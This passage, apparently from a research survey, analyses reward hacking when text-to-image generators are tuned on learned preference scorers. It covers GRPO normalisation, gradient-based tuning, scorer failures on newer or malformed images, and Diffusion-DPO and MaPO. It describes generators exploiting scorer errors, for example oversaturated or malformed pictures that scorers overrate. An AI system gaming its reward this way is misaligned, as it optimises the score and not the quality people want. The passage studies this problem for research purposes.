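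Ba and colleagues also point out that the highest score a picture can deserve depends on its prompt. The best possible picture of a grey pebble may deserve a lower score than the best possible picture of a palace. If $v_{\max}$ is the highest true value that any picture for a prompt can have, then a picture whose score $r(x)$ is above $v_{\max}$ has an error of at least $r(x) - v_{\max}$, which grows as the score rises. They blame training towards one target score for all prompts, but the target in their loss is a constant, so it doesn't change the gradient. The problem seems more likely to come from maximising the score without an upper limit.

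Without a penalty, the generator that maximizes the score makes only the top-scoring image. Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is inevitable and isn't due to deficiencies in scorers, whereas the DRaFT paper had blamed such deficiencies. The disagreement is partly about words, because Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" mainly for the loss of variety. The objective causes that loss even with a perfect scorer, though the one surviving image would be the best there is. Quality suffers only if the scorer is flawed. The generator then makes the image for which value plus error is greatest, and such an image usually has a large positive error. Among 1,000 equally good images with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, the top-scoring image is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations.

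### Dividing by the spread of the scores

GRPO adds a problem of its own because it divides by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores in a group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Pref-GRPO* that this puts a factor of $1/\sigma$ in the group's gradient. When a scorer gives nearly the same number to several similar images, $\sigma$ is very small and the factor is very large. They call the result an "illusory advantage".

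Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, give an example in which one group of images has CLIP scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 and another has scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups get advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. The squared advantages in a group average 1 unless all its scores are equal, so a group of nearly equal images has as much influence as a group in which one image is clearly best.

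The advantages become less reliable as the true values in a group get closer together. Suppose every score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the true values in a group have a standard deviation of 0.011, the advantages correlate with them at about 0.98. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.0011, the correlation drops to about 0.48, but the update is just as large.

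Sun and colleagues describe such small differences as noise, but while purely random noise would mostly cancel out over thousands of groups, a small consistent bias does not. If a scorer adds 0.001 for slightly stronger colour, the addition matters little in a group with a clear winner. In a group of nearly equal images, it decides the order, and normalisation then turns it into a full-size push towards stronger colour. These pushes add up because they go in the same direction from one prompt to the next.

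The division also weakens the KL penalty. If $\sigma$ is held fixed, maximising $\mathbb{E}[r]/\sigma - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}$, so the effective penalty coefficient is $\beta\sigma$. For the two groups of CLIP scores above, this makes the penalty ten times weaker in the group whose images are nearly tied. In the example of the garish pictures, a tenfold cut in $\beta$ raised their share from 2.7% to 99.6%. The comparison is rough, since $\sigma$ changes as the generator does. As the outputs become more alike, their scores usually do too, so $\sigma$ shrinks and the penalty weakens just as the remaining score differences become less trustworthy.

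Leaving out the division can also cause problems, because the size of the updates would then depend on the scorer's scale. Sun and colleagues warn that a large scale can make training unstable, while a small one makes it slow. They instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which treats all prompts alike. They also raise each centred score to a power greater than 1 and keep its sign. With a power of 2, a score difference one-tenth as large counts one-hundredth as much.

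When FLUX was tuned with the same mix of HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores, it scored 0.67 on GenEval with their method and 0.54 with ordinary GRPO, compared with 0.66 untuned. This fits their diagnosis but doesn't isolate the effect of the division, because the method changes two things at once. GenEval also checks objects rather than preference. The power rule assumes that large score differences are more trustworthy than small ones. In a group of seven ordinary pictures and one garish one, the garish picture has by far the largest advantage, and the rule would increase its lead.

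Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A second model compares the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the second model ranks four images in a consistent order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Normalising these gives advantages of 1.342, 0.447, −0.447 and −1.342, the same as in both groups of CLIP scores. Near-ties therefore still get full-size updates whenever the comparisons are consistent, although Wang and colleagues argue that win rates avoid the illusory advantage by spreading the rewards out. Their results suggest that the method does work better, but if so, the reason is more likely that the second model orders similar images more accurately.

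### What the scorer's gradients add

Many people suspect that ReFL and DRaFT, which backpropagate through the scorer, find its errors faster than policy-gradient methods do. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) offers this as a hypothesis.

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly, often invisibly, so that the network's output changes a lot. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the network's gradient. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. For small changes of the same overall size, a change along the gradient raises the score nearly 900 times as much (the square root of 786,432) as a typical change in a random direction. Someone who only tried random changes and checked the score would have very little chance of finding such an alteration.

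A generator under tuning has less freedom than an attacker. It can't store a separate pattern of pixel changes for every picture, because the same weights serve all prompts, so it mostly learns patterns that raise the score across many pictures. Also, without shortcuts such as clipping, normalisation or truncated backpropagation, methods that backpropagate through the scorer and methods that don't both estimate the slope of the average score with respect to the generator's weights. The estimate from backpropagation is usually much less noisy. This affects how fast the generator reaches a kind of picture that the scorer overrates more than it affects whether making such pictures raises the average score.

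The shortcuts taken in backpropagation may matter more than the gradients. ReFL backpropagates through one late denoising step, and some versions of DRaFT through only the last few. Jena and colleagues found that the early steps determine the broad kind of picture and the late ones add fine detail. Truncated backpropagation should therefore mainly affect detail, and Zhang and colleagues show over-detailed images with high-frequency noise from both methods. But Sun and colleagues also report high-frequency artefacts from GRPO, which doesn't use the scorer's gradients.

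Zhang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods and had people compare the results. On users' prompts, ReFL reached the highest score, 1.290, but people ranked it fourth. They ranked the team's own policy-gradient method first, though it scored only 0.845. ReFL may simply have been optimised further. DRaFT is a better comparison because it scored 0.818, close to the policy-gradient method, yet people ranked it third. However, the methods differed in more than their access to the scorer's gradients. DRaFT used much smaller batches because it needed more memory, and the policy-gradient method included an extra loss on ordinary captioned images, partly to prevent overoptimisation.

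Which method is faster also depends on whether speed is measured in steps or hours. The policy-gradient method converged in about 1,000 steps and DRaFT in about 4,000, but the policy-gradient method took 12.1 hours, compared with 8.4 for DRaFT and 6.9 for ReFL.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat exploitation under backpropagation as an adversarial attack on the scorer. They measure the sharpness of the score, meaning how far it can drop when each image changes by a small fixed amount:

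$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x + \epsilon)\Big]$$

If a tiny change to an image removes its high score, the score probably doesn't reflect anything people would notice. Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with a version of DRaFT and tracked sharpness, $S$, during training. Sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67), but two quantities that both drift during a training run will correlate even if neither affects the other. Better evidence for a causal link is that training on the lowest score in each image's neighbourhood, instead of the image's own score, raised HPSv2 without lowering the other scorers' ratings.

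Using those other scorers in place of human raters is risky because scorers can share a weakness. When Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX on HPSv2 with a policy-gradient method, which has no access to the scorer's gradients, the pictures became oversaturated. Yet PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor all gave them higher average scores than the untuned model's pictures. Tuning on another scorer, UnifiedReward, in the same way produced unnaturally dark pictures. Policy-gradient methods can also push a score as high as methods that use the scorer's gradients. In the experiments of Xue and colleagues, GRPO, a policy-gradient method, ended slightly above ReFL, which uses those gradients, on HPS-v2.1.

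Tuning can exploit a scorer's errors without access to the scorer's gradients. Gradients probably help it find errors in fine texture faster, but none of these studies fairly compares methods that use gradients with methods that don't. A fair test would use the same generator, scorer, prompts and penalty, stop each method at the same average score, and ask people which pictures they prefer.

### When the scorer extrapolates correctly

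Tuning on a scorer can still improve a generator a great deal. People preferred the pictures from Zhang and colleagues' tuned generator to those from the untuned Stable Diffusion 2 in 80.3% of comparisons. ImageReward's scores guided that improvement, even though its annotators had never seen that generator's output.

For tuning to make pictures worse, the scorer has to overrate some kind of picture relative to others for the same prompt, and by enough to outweigh that kind's rarity. Under the ideal solution, a kind that makes up a share $s$ of the reference model's output grows to one half when its score exceeds that of the rest by

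$$\beta \log \frac{1 - s}{s}$$

The required lead is $4.6\beta$ for a share of 1% and $13.8\beta$ for a share of one in a million. A bad kind of picture that is 10,000 times rarer therefore needs only three times the scoring error to become common.

Rarity protects against a scorer's errors more in practice than in this formula, because a policy-gradient method learns only from the images it generates. A run of 100,000 images will probably not include a one-in-a-million picture. The generator can still reach such a picture through intermediate ones, each slightly more garish and higher-scoring than the last. This can happen if the scorer's ratings rise steadily with colour strength. If the scorer overrates an isolated oddity but gives similar images low scores, the generator may never learn to produce it.

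Good extrapolation on most unfamiliar pictures isn't enough to rule this out. Uehara and colleagues note that when a scorer learns from a fixed dataset, the region outside the data can be extensive, which leaves room for many kinds of picture that nobody has rated. Underrated kinds become rare and cause no visible trouble, though some good pictures go with them. An overrated kind spreads, and a single one that the generator can reach is sufficient. (Some methods therefore penalise the generator, or lower the score, where the scorer is uncertain.)

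Ba and colleagues expect weak scorers to be easier to exploit than accurate ones. They count CLIP as weak, since it picks the image people prefer in 60.3% of cases, and count two scorers that do so in about 88% of cases as strong. Their expectation is reasonable, because a scorer that is wrong less often probably makes fewer large errors. But a scorer that is accurate on average can still make a large error on a rare kind of picture.

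## What experiments show about scorers on tuned and newer generators

When a scorer misjudges a tuned generator's images, it may be missing a flaw that it also misses in untuned images, and that tuning has only made more common. Or the error may appear only on images unlike those the annotators compared. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to run the same test on images from before and after tuning, and few have done so.

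### Errors that come before tuning

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, tested scorers on an untuned generator. Their benchmark, TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment), has 550 prompts. They took 100 from existing collections and wrote the other 450, of which 150 ask for a specific number of objects, such as "a realistic photo of four deer", and 300 ask for two different objects together. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 50 images for each prompt, 27,500 in all. Three annotators marked each image good or bad, mainly by whether it matched its prompt, and a majority marked 41.6% of the images good.

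The table gives each scorer's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Scorer | Collected prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
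| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |

On the counting prompts, PickScore ranked the bad image higher in about 27% of such pairs, and ImageReward did so in about 34%. GRPO depends on this kind of ranking, because both images in a pair come from the same generator and prompt.

PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, included images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. But users of the Pick-a-Pic app probably seldom asked for six teddy bears, and they chose the image they preferred, whereas TIA2's annotators judged how well the image matched the prompt. The errors can't be due to tuning, but these differences in prompts and rating criteria could account for some of them.

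Tuning pushes a generator toward the highest scores, so mistakes at the top of the ranking do the most harm. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy at the top with average precision, which is roughly the share of good images among the top scorers, with extra weight on the highest ranks. On the counting prompts, PickScore's average precision was 0.711 for the top five images out of 50 and 0.650 for the top 25, while ImageReward's was 0.611 and 0.570. So among 50 images from an untuned generator, a very high score was still a better sign of a good image than a fairly high one.

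Selecting from more candidates can reverse this. The team also picked the top-scoring image out of 16, 64 or 256 from the untuned generator. When BLIP-2, a general model of images and text, was the scorer, the chosen images got worse as the number of candidates grew. The other scorers mostly chose better images, though some picks showed objects cut off at the edge or looked less realistic. Since the generator was untuned, it could already make images with these errors.

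Kim and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on several scorers and showed sample pictures that looked worse and matched the prompt less well after excessive tuning. For the human evaluation, however, they chose one checkpoint (a saved copy of the generator) from each run. The evaluation therefore compares tuning targets, including the team's own corrected score, TextNorm, but doesn't track how the pictures worsen as tuning continues.

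### Older scorers on newer generators

Even before tuning, a generator may be newer than the images a scorer was trained on. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of several scorers on HPDv2 and on HPDv3, which includes images from newer generators.

| Scorer | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.1% | 48.6% | 16.5 |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 15.4 |
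| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 14.2 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 18.0 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 8.5 |

The older scorers lose 14 to 18 points, while HPSv3, which was trained on HPDv3's training images, loses only half as much. This difference suggests shift, but HPDv3's pairs may simply be harder, because CLIP also loses 16.5 points and was never trained on human choices between images.

HPSv3 also has a much larger network, built on a vision-language model instead of CLIP. Ma and colleagues credit its accuracy to both the network and the wider range of training images, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

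In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a more specific complaint about scorers that use CLIP or the similar model BLIP. They argue that such scorers mark down images with rich detail, which the best new generators produce. Their reasoning starts from an approximation for the CLIP score of an image $v$ and a text $t$:

$$\text{CLIP}(v, t) \approx \frac{I(v; t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}$$

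Here $I(v; t)$ is the information the image and the text share, $I(v)$ is the total information in the image, and $I(t)$ is the total in the text. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. An image that shows exactly those 4 units scores $4/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 1$. An image that shows the same 4 and adds 12 units of lighting, texture and background scores $4/\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 0.5$. This is only an analogy, because the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, but it gives a prediction to test.

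Ba and colleagues had a language model enrich simple prompts, then generated images from the original and enriched prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The images from the enriched prompts had lower average CLIP scores (0.326 against 0.340) and lower ImageReward scores (0.914 against 0.955). HPSv2 barely changed, from 0.277 to 0.276, and PickScore went from 22.034 to 22.012. The fall in PickScore is negligible, because the Flow-GRPO experiments raised it by about 70 times as much. An aesthetics predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, rose from 6.555 to 6.780.

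A second test seems to contradict the complaint. The researchers added a third image to pairs from Pick-a-Pic, made by a newer generator from an enriched version of the prompt. PickScore scored this new image higher than the one people had preferred in 75.4% of cases, HPSv2 in 71.6%, ImageReward in 58.0% and CLIP in 52.8%.

The two tests are compatible. The first changes only the detail, not the generator. In the second, the rich image also comes from a better generator, and most of the scorers rate it higher for that. PickScore therefore seems to extrapolate fairly well from old generators to new ones, even if added detail does little to raise its scores.

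Neither test directly measures what people prefer. In the second, Ba and colleagues ranked the new image first because of how they had made it, then trained two scorers on that ranking. One, ICT, measures how much of the prompt an image contains and is meant not to penalise extras. The other, HP, looks only at the image. Both reach 100% on pairs that include a new image, but a network could do that just by recognising the newer generator. On pairs that people had labelled, ICT gets 64.7% and HP 65.0%, well below PickScore's 74.8%. ICT and HP appear to be the scorers that Ba's group later counted as strong because they were right about 88% of the time. If so, that figure depends a lot on labels that came from the group's own ranking rather than from annotators.

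Results from the tuned generators are better evidence that people like richer images. Ten annotators compared outputs for 300 prompts and preferred the HP-tuned generator to the untuned one in 70.9% of cases, and to the PickScore-tuned one in 61.7%. Annotators did not compare the PickScore-tuned generator with the untuned one, so PickScore may have been a weaker tuning target than HP without making people like the images less. On the GenEval test of objects, tuning on PickScore lowered the overall score from 0.69 to 0.66 and colour accuracy from 0.80 to 0.74.

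If people prefer the richer images, the scorers are wrong to rate them slightly lower, but the cause is unclear. Ba and colleagues attribute the error to how CLIP and BLIP learned to match images to text, which would make it a blind spot. They also say existing datasets contain mostly lower-quality images, which would make it an effect of distribution shift. Training the same CLIP-based network on human choices between plain and rich images would help distinguish these two explanations.

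### Tuning on one scorer and watching the others

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, followed several scores during tuning. Their generator was Janus-Pro, which builds an image token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence, instead of removing noise. They tuned it on four targets:

- HPS, here in its second version, HPSv2;
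- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
- ORM, a vision-language model that others had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Tuning on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetics predictor but lowered the scores from Grounding DINO and ORM. Tuning on either of those two raised that scorer's score but lowered HPS, the aesthetics predictor and DeQA, a measure of image quality. The combined target gave steadier and more moderate gains. PickScore and two other general scorers didn't rise consistently under any of the targets.

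The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but the plots for HPS stop at step 1,200 because the metrics began to collapse shortly afterwards. Hong and colleagues don't say whether HPS also collapsed. If it did, the training broke down, which is not the same as overoptimisation.

The team treats the mismatch between scores as a direct sign of reward hacking, but a simpler explanation is enough for the detector, Grounding DINO. The developers chose a target that covers only part of what people want. Grounding DINO doesn't measure beauty, so a generator tuned on it can make plain pictures without exploiting any mistake in the detector.

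The HPS run is more worrying because tuning raised HPS without consistently raising PickScore, even though both scorers learned from human choices. One would expect this if some of the gain came from errors in HPS that PickScore doesn't share. But nobody can tell how much of the gain was real without human judgments of the images.

Agreement between scorers wouldn't have settled the matter either. *Follow-Your-Preference*, a 2025 paper on image inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture), describes training on pairs that a scorer had labelled. The model trained on HPSv2's labels came first or second in 9 of 12 evaluations by public scorers when the generator was FLUX.1 Fill, and in 4 of 12 when it was BrushNet. The paper attributes this to biases that HPSv2 shares with many other scorers. HPSv2 might also have produced better labels, and scores from other scorers can't distinguish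 between these explanations.

### Malformed objects

Whichever target Hong and colleagues used, the tuned generator made malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a person with a bear's head. To test whether scorers detect such artefacts, the team put together 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair share a prompt, and people had marked one as free of artefacts and the other as flawed. The accuracy column counts a tie as half right.

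| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so HPS did no better than guessing, despite its high accuracy on the HPDv2 test set. Aesthetic Score tended to favour the flawed image, doing worse than guessing by a margin that chance would not easily explain.

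ORM, Grounding DINO and UnifiedReward mostly failed in a less harmful way, by giving both images the same score. When their scores differed, they were right 74% to 78% of the time. In GRPO, equal scores don't favour either image, so such a scorer won't remove many artefacts but will seldom reward them. HPS, by contrast, gave the flawed image the higher score in 94 pairs.

The flawed images would be evidence of a shift caused by tuning only if they came from a tuned generator. Hong and colleagues describe the images as model-generated, but they don't name the generator or say whether it had been tuned, in either the paper or its supplement. The test therefore shows that the scorers are poor at spotting malformed objects, but not whether tuning the generator makes them any worse at it.

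Two other facts suggest that much of the problem existed before preference tuning. GPT-4o, a vision-language model used as a judge, rated images from the smaller untuned Janus-Pro as less realistic than those from every tuned version, so unrealistic pictures were probably common from the start. Malformed bodies were also common in the images people rated for ImageReward, whose annotators marked a body problem in about a fifth of them. ImageReward did better than the other existing scorers in the table, perhaps because its training data included such images, but it still got almost a third of the pairs wrong.

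ArtifactReward is the team's remedy. It uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and asks it whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The team changed the question without changing the model's weights, starting with a one-sentence question and about 200 labelled images. An automatic procedure found images the model got wrong, had a language model work out why and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that made the correct answers most probable. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The paper reports no separate test set, so the 80% accuracy may be too high if the same images helped to shape the question.

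The next table shows GPT-4o's ratings of images generated from WISE prompts, which require general knowledge. One prompt, for example, is for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. The two sizes of Janus-Pro have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Generator | Tuning target | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 |
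| 1 billion | HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
| 1 billion | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 |
| 7 billion | None | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| 7 billion | HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| 7 billion | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS made pictures from both sizes of generator more realistic but lowered their aesthetic quality. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. Their other runs support this explanation. When they added ArtifactReward to Grounding DINO, which doesn't reward vivid colour, the small generator's aesthetic rating rose from 0.4395 to 0.5065.

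Tuning on HPS alone improved all three ratings of the small generator but made the large one's images less realistic and less faithful to their prompts. A second benchmark, judged by two fine-tuned language models, showed the same pattern. The small generator's total rose from 0.9114 to 0.9307, while the large one's fell from 0.9806 to 0.9564. On a third benchmark, which measures how faithful images are to reality or to the prompt, both generators scored slightly lower after tuning. Perhaps the small generator had enough crude faults for tuning to correct, while in the large one most of the remaining gain in HPS came from colour. That would fit the earlier account, in which tuning can help at first and do harm later.

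ArtifactReward and all these judges are models, and GPT-4o and Qwen may miss the same artefacts. The paper has no human comparison of the tuned generators' images. ArtifactReward is also a frozen scorer once its question is fixed, so a generator tuned against it for long enough could learn to exploit its errors.

### Judging a run checkpoint by checkpoint

Yang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large using Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, once with HPSv3 as the reward and once with their own scorer, DiT-Reward. Both scorers were trained on the same mixture of human choices, but DiT-Reward reuses the network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, while HPSv3 uses a vision-language model. Every 60 tuning steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated images for 2,048 prompts on prompt alignment, visual quality, realism and detail.

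During the DiT-Reward run, the average DiT-Reward score rose steadily from −0.94 to 5.06. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this 6-point gap means a 99.8% chance that a person prefers the tuned image. Ratings from the outside judges improved far less. GPT-5's rating went from 7.29 for the untuned generator to an average of 7.41 over the 18 checkpoints from step 60 to step 1,080. Gemini's rating went from 6.53 to an average of 7.02 over the same checkpoints. Both sets of ratings peaked while the DiT-Reward score was still rising.

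Tuning on HPSv3 did less well. Its average score over the same checkpoints was 7.18 from GPT-5, below the untuned generator's score, and 6.61 from Gemini, slightly above it. In both runs, obvious damage appeared at around step 1,020, with stiff, front-facing subjects and invented details.

Of the experiments covered so far, this one gives the clearest sign of a scorer's scores diverging from image quality during tuning, because the untuned generator provides a baseline for each judge. It also shows that the rated images don't fully determine a scorer's errors. HPSv3 and DiT-Reward had learned from the same human choices, but HPSv3 pushed the generator towards strong colour and contrast, while DiT-Reward pushed it towards muted colours and faces that didn't belong in the picture. The difference must come from the scorers' networks and training, which affect how they extrapolate.

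The outside ratings don't show whether the generator made more of something that HPSv3 had always overrated or began making images that HPSv3 could score only by extrapolation. To find out, researchers could collect images with the same fault, such as excessive contrast, from early and late in tuning and have people compare them with normal ones. If HPSv3 is wrong equally often in both groups, the fault has only become more common.

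The spread of scores is weaker evidence. *HPSv3++* reports that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during tuning, but this would happen even with a perfect scorer if the images became more alike.

Most of the human evaluations compared finished generators. In *Z-Reward* (2026), annotators compared images from the tuned generator and the baseline without knowing which was which, and their preferences agreed with the gains in the scorer's ratings. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) includes human comparisons on 30 prompts, on the grounds that scorers alone can't determine whether images are better. Ma and colleagues tuned one generator on ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 in turn and report that all four improved the quality and appeal of its images.

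These results are good evidence that tuning on a scorer doesn't usually ruin a generator, but they don't show how accurate the scorer still is. A tuned generator can beat the original in most comparisons even if the scorer can no longer correctly rank two of the tuned generator's own images, a ranking the next step of GRPO would use.

None of these studies measured how often a scorer agrees with people at successive checkpoints. Such a study would need at least two people to judge each pair. Let $a$ be the rate at which the scorer agrees with a person and $h$ the rate at which two people agree. The shortfall $h - a$ allows for pairs that are simply hard to judge. With subscript 0 for the untuned generator and $t$ for a later checkpoint, the shortfall that tuning has added is

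$$(h_t - a_t) - (h_0 - a_0)$$

Suppose people agree with each other 70% of the time on pairs of untuned images, and the scorer agrees with them 66% of the time. At a later checkpoint, the rates are 68% and 55%. The gap has grown from 4 points to 13, so tuning has added 9. The original 4 may come from the scorer's blind spots or from its unfamiliarity with the base generator. Some pairs should compare a tuned image with an untuned one, as in the example of the garish pictures.

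To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the scorer's agreement from 70% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,400 pairs at each checkpoint. Ten checkpoints would take 14,000 pairs, only about a tenth of the number in the ImageReward data.

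## Training directly on rated pairs made by other generators

Diffusion-DPO tunes a generator directly on preference pairs, without a frozen scorer, but distribution shift can still affect it. The method implicitly fits a score to the old pairs through the generator's own probabilities, and this score is no more reliable than a frozen scorer would be on images that nobody compared.

### The score inside the loss

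Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023, adapting Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for language models. The derivation starts from the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, in which each image's probability under the reference model is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x, c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

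$Z$ is too hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the scores of two images for the same prompt. We can then put the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the generator under training, $p_\theta$, in place of the ideal one:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^+ \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+ \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^- \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^- \mid c)}\right)$$

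This is the loss used to fit an ordinary scorer, except that an image's score is $\beta \log (p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$, where $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the image's probabilities under the tuned generator and the reference model. This implicit score is zero for every image before tuning. It becomes positive for images that the generator learns to make more often than the reference model does, and negative for those it learns to make less often.

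Diffusion-DPO replaces these hard-to-compute probabilities with prediction errors. It picks a random step $t$, adds known noise $\epsilon$ to each image in the pair, and has both networks predict that noise. For each image it computes

$$d(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)\|^2$$

which is negative when the tuned network predicts the noise better than the reference network. The loss is then $-\log \sigma\big(-\beta k_t\,[d(x^+) - d(x^-)]\big)$, where $k_t$ is a weight for the step. Training makes the generator relatively better at denoising preferred images than rejected ones.

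The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. With $\beta = 1$, it drops from 0.69 to 0.22 if the preferred image becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable. It drops to the same value if the preferred and rejected images become eight times and twice as probable, respectively, or if they fall to a half and an eighth of their old probabilities. In that last case, the lost probability must go to other images, and the pair's label contains no information about whether those are any good.

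The second case occurs in practice. In *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, Wu, Huang and colleagues found that the log-ratio of rejected images kept rising during tuning with D3PO, a close relative of Diffusion-DPO, under all three scorers they tried. D3PO draws its pairs from the generator itself, so pairs from other generators can't be the cause. The researchers added a penalty meant to keep rejected images from becoming more probable than they were under the reference model.

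An ordinary scorer gives a new image a number that people can check against their own judgment. But when Diffusion-DPO fits a generator to the rated images, it also changes how often the generator makes unrated ones, because the same weights produce both.

### Pairs the generator would almost never make

Suppose both images in a pair are cartoons, and the generator produces a cartoon once in a million images. If training makes good cartoons ten times as probable and leaves bad ones unchanged, the loss for the pair drops from 0.69 to 0.10 at $\beta = 1$. The generator has learned the label almost perfectly, but it still produces a cartoon at most about once in 100,000 images. Any change in its usual output happens because the weights adjusted for cartoons also generate its other images.

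Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, call the gap between the preference data and the reference model "reference mismatch". It corresponds to the factor $p_{\text{ref}}/\mu$, the part of the shift that exists before tuning. They trace the harm to DPO's assumption that the pairs come from the ideal tuned generator. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption, since the formula for $r$ holds for every image the reference model can make. With a finite dataset, the source of the pairs still matters because the implicit score is accurate only near the images that people compared. It wouldn't matter with unlimited pairs of every kind and a flexible enough network.

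Hong and colleagues also consider cases where the developer wants the generator to move away from the reference model. For example, a reference model that rarely makes cartoons makes it harder to train a cartoon generator. Lowering $\beta$ would weaken the reference model's influence, but they argue that this often damages image quality as well.

Their method, MaPO, drops the reference model. Let $\ell(x)$ be the generator's ordinary denoising error on an image. The loss is

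$$\ell(x^+) - \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \sigma\big(\phi(\ell(x^+)) - \phi(\ell(x^-))\big), \qquad \phi(\ell) = \left(\frac{\ell}{e^{\ell} - 1}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The first term is standard training on the preferred image. In the second, $\phi$ turns the denoising error into a score between 0 and 1, with small errors scoring close to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the score falls as the error grows. DPO's log-ratios are unbounded, but two of these scores can differ by at most 1, so pushing a pair ever further apart does little to improve the objective.

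To test MaPO under different amounts of mismatch, the team took 20,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 and generated images for them with FLUX.1-Schnell, a newer model than the Stable Diffusion XL they were tuning. Vision-language models filtered the images into pairs for three tasks: representing a culture, avoiding unsafe content and drawing in a cartoon style. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO was smallest on the cultural task, which had the least mismatch, and largest on the cartoon task, which had the most. After training on the same 5,000 cartoon pairs, the model tuned with MaPO drew a landscape as a cartoon, while the one tuned with Diffusion-DPO did not.

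The trend fits the explanation, but it rests on three tasks that differ in other ways besides their mismatch. The judges were also vision-language models, the same kind of model that had selected the training pairs. MaPO makes two changes to Diffusion-DPO: it removes the reference model and adds ordinary training on preferred images. Adding the same training term to Diffusion-DPO would show how much of the gain comes from each change.

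The team's results on Pick-a-Pic v2 itself, where mismatch was lowest, show a risk in that added term.

| Stable Diffusion XL, tuned with | Aesthetic score | HPS-v2.1 (× 100) | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.03 | 30.0 | 22.4 |
| Ordinary training on preferred images | 5.95 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
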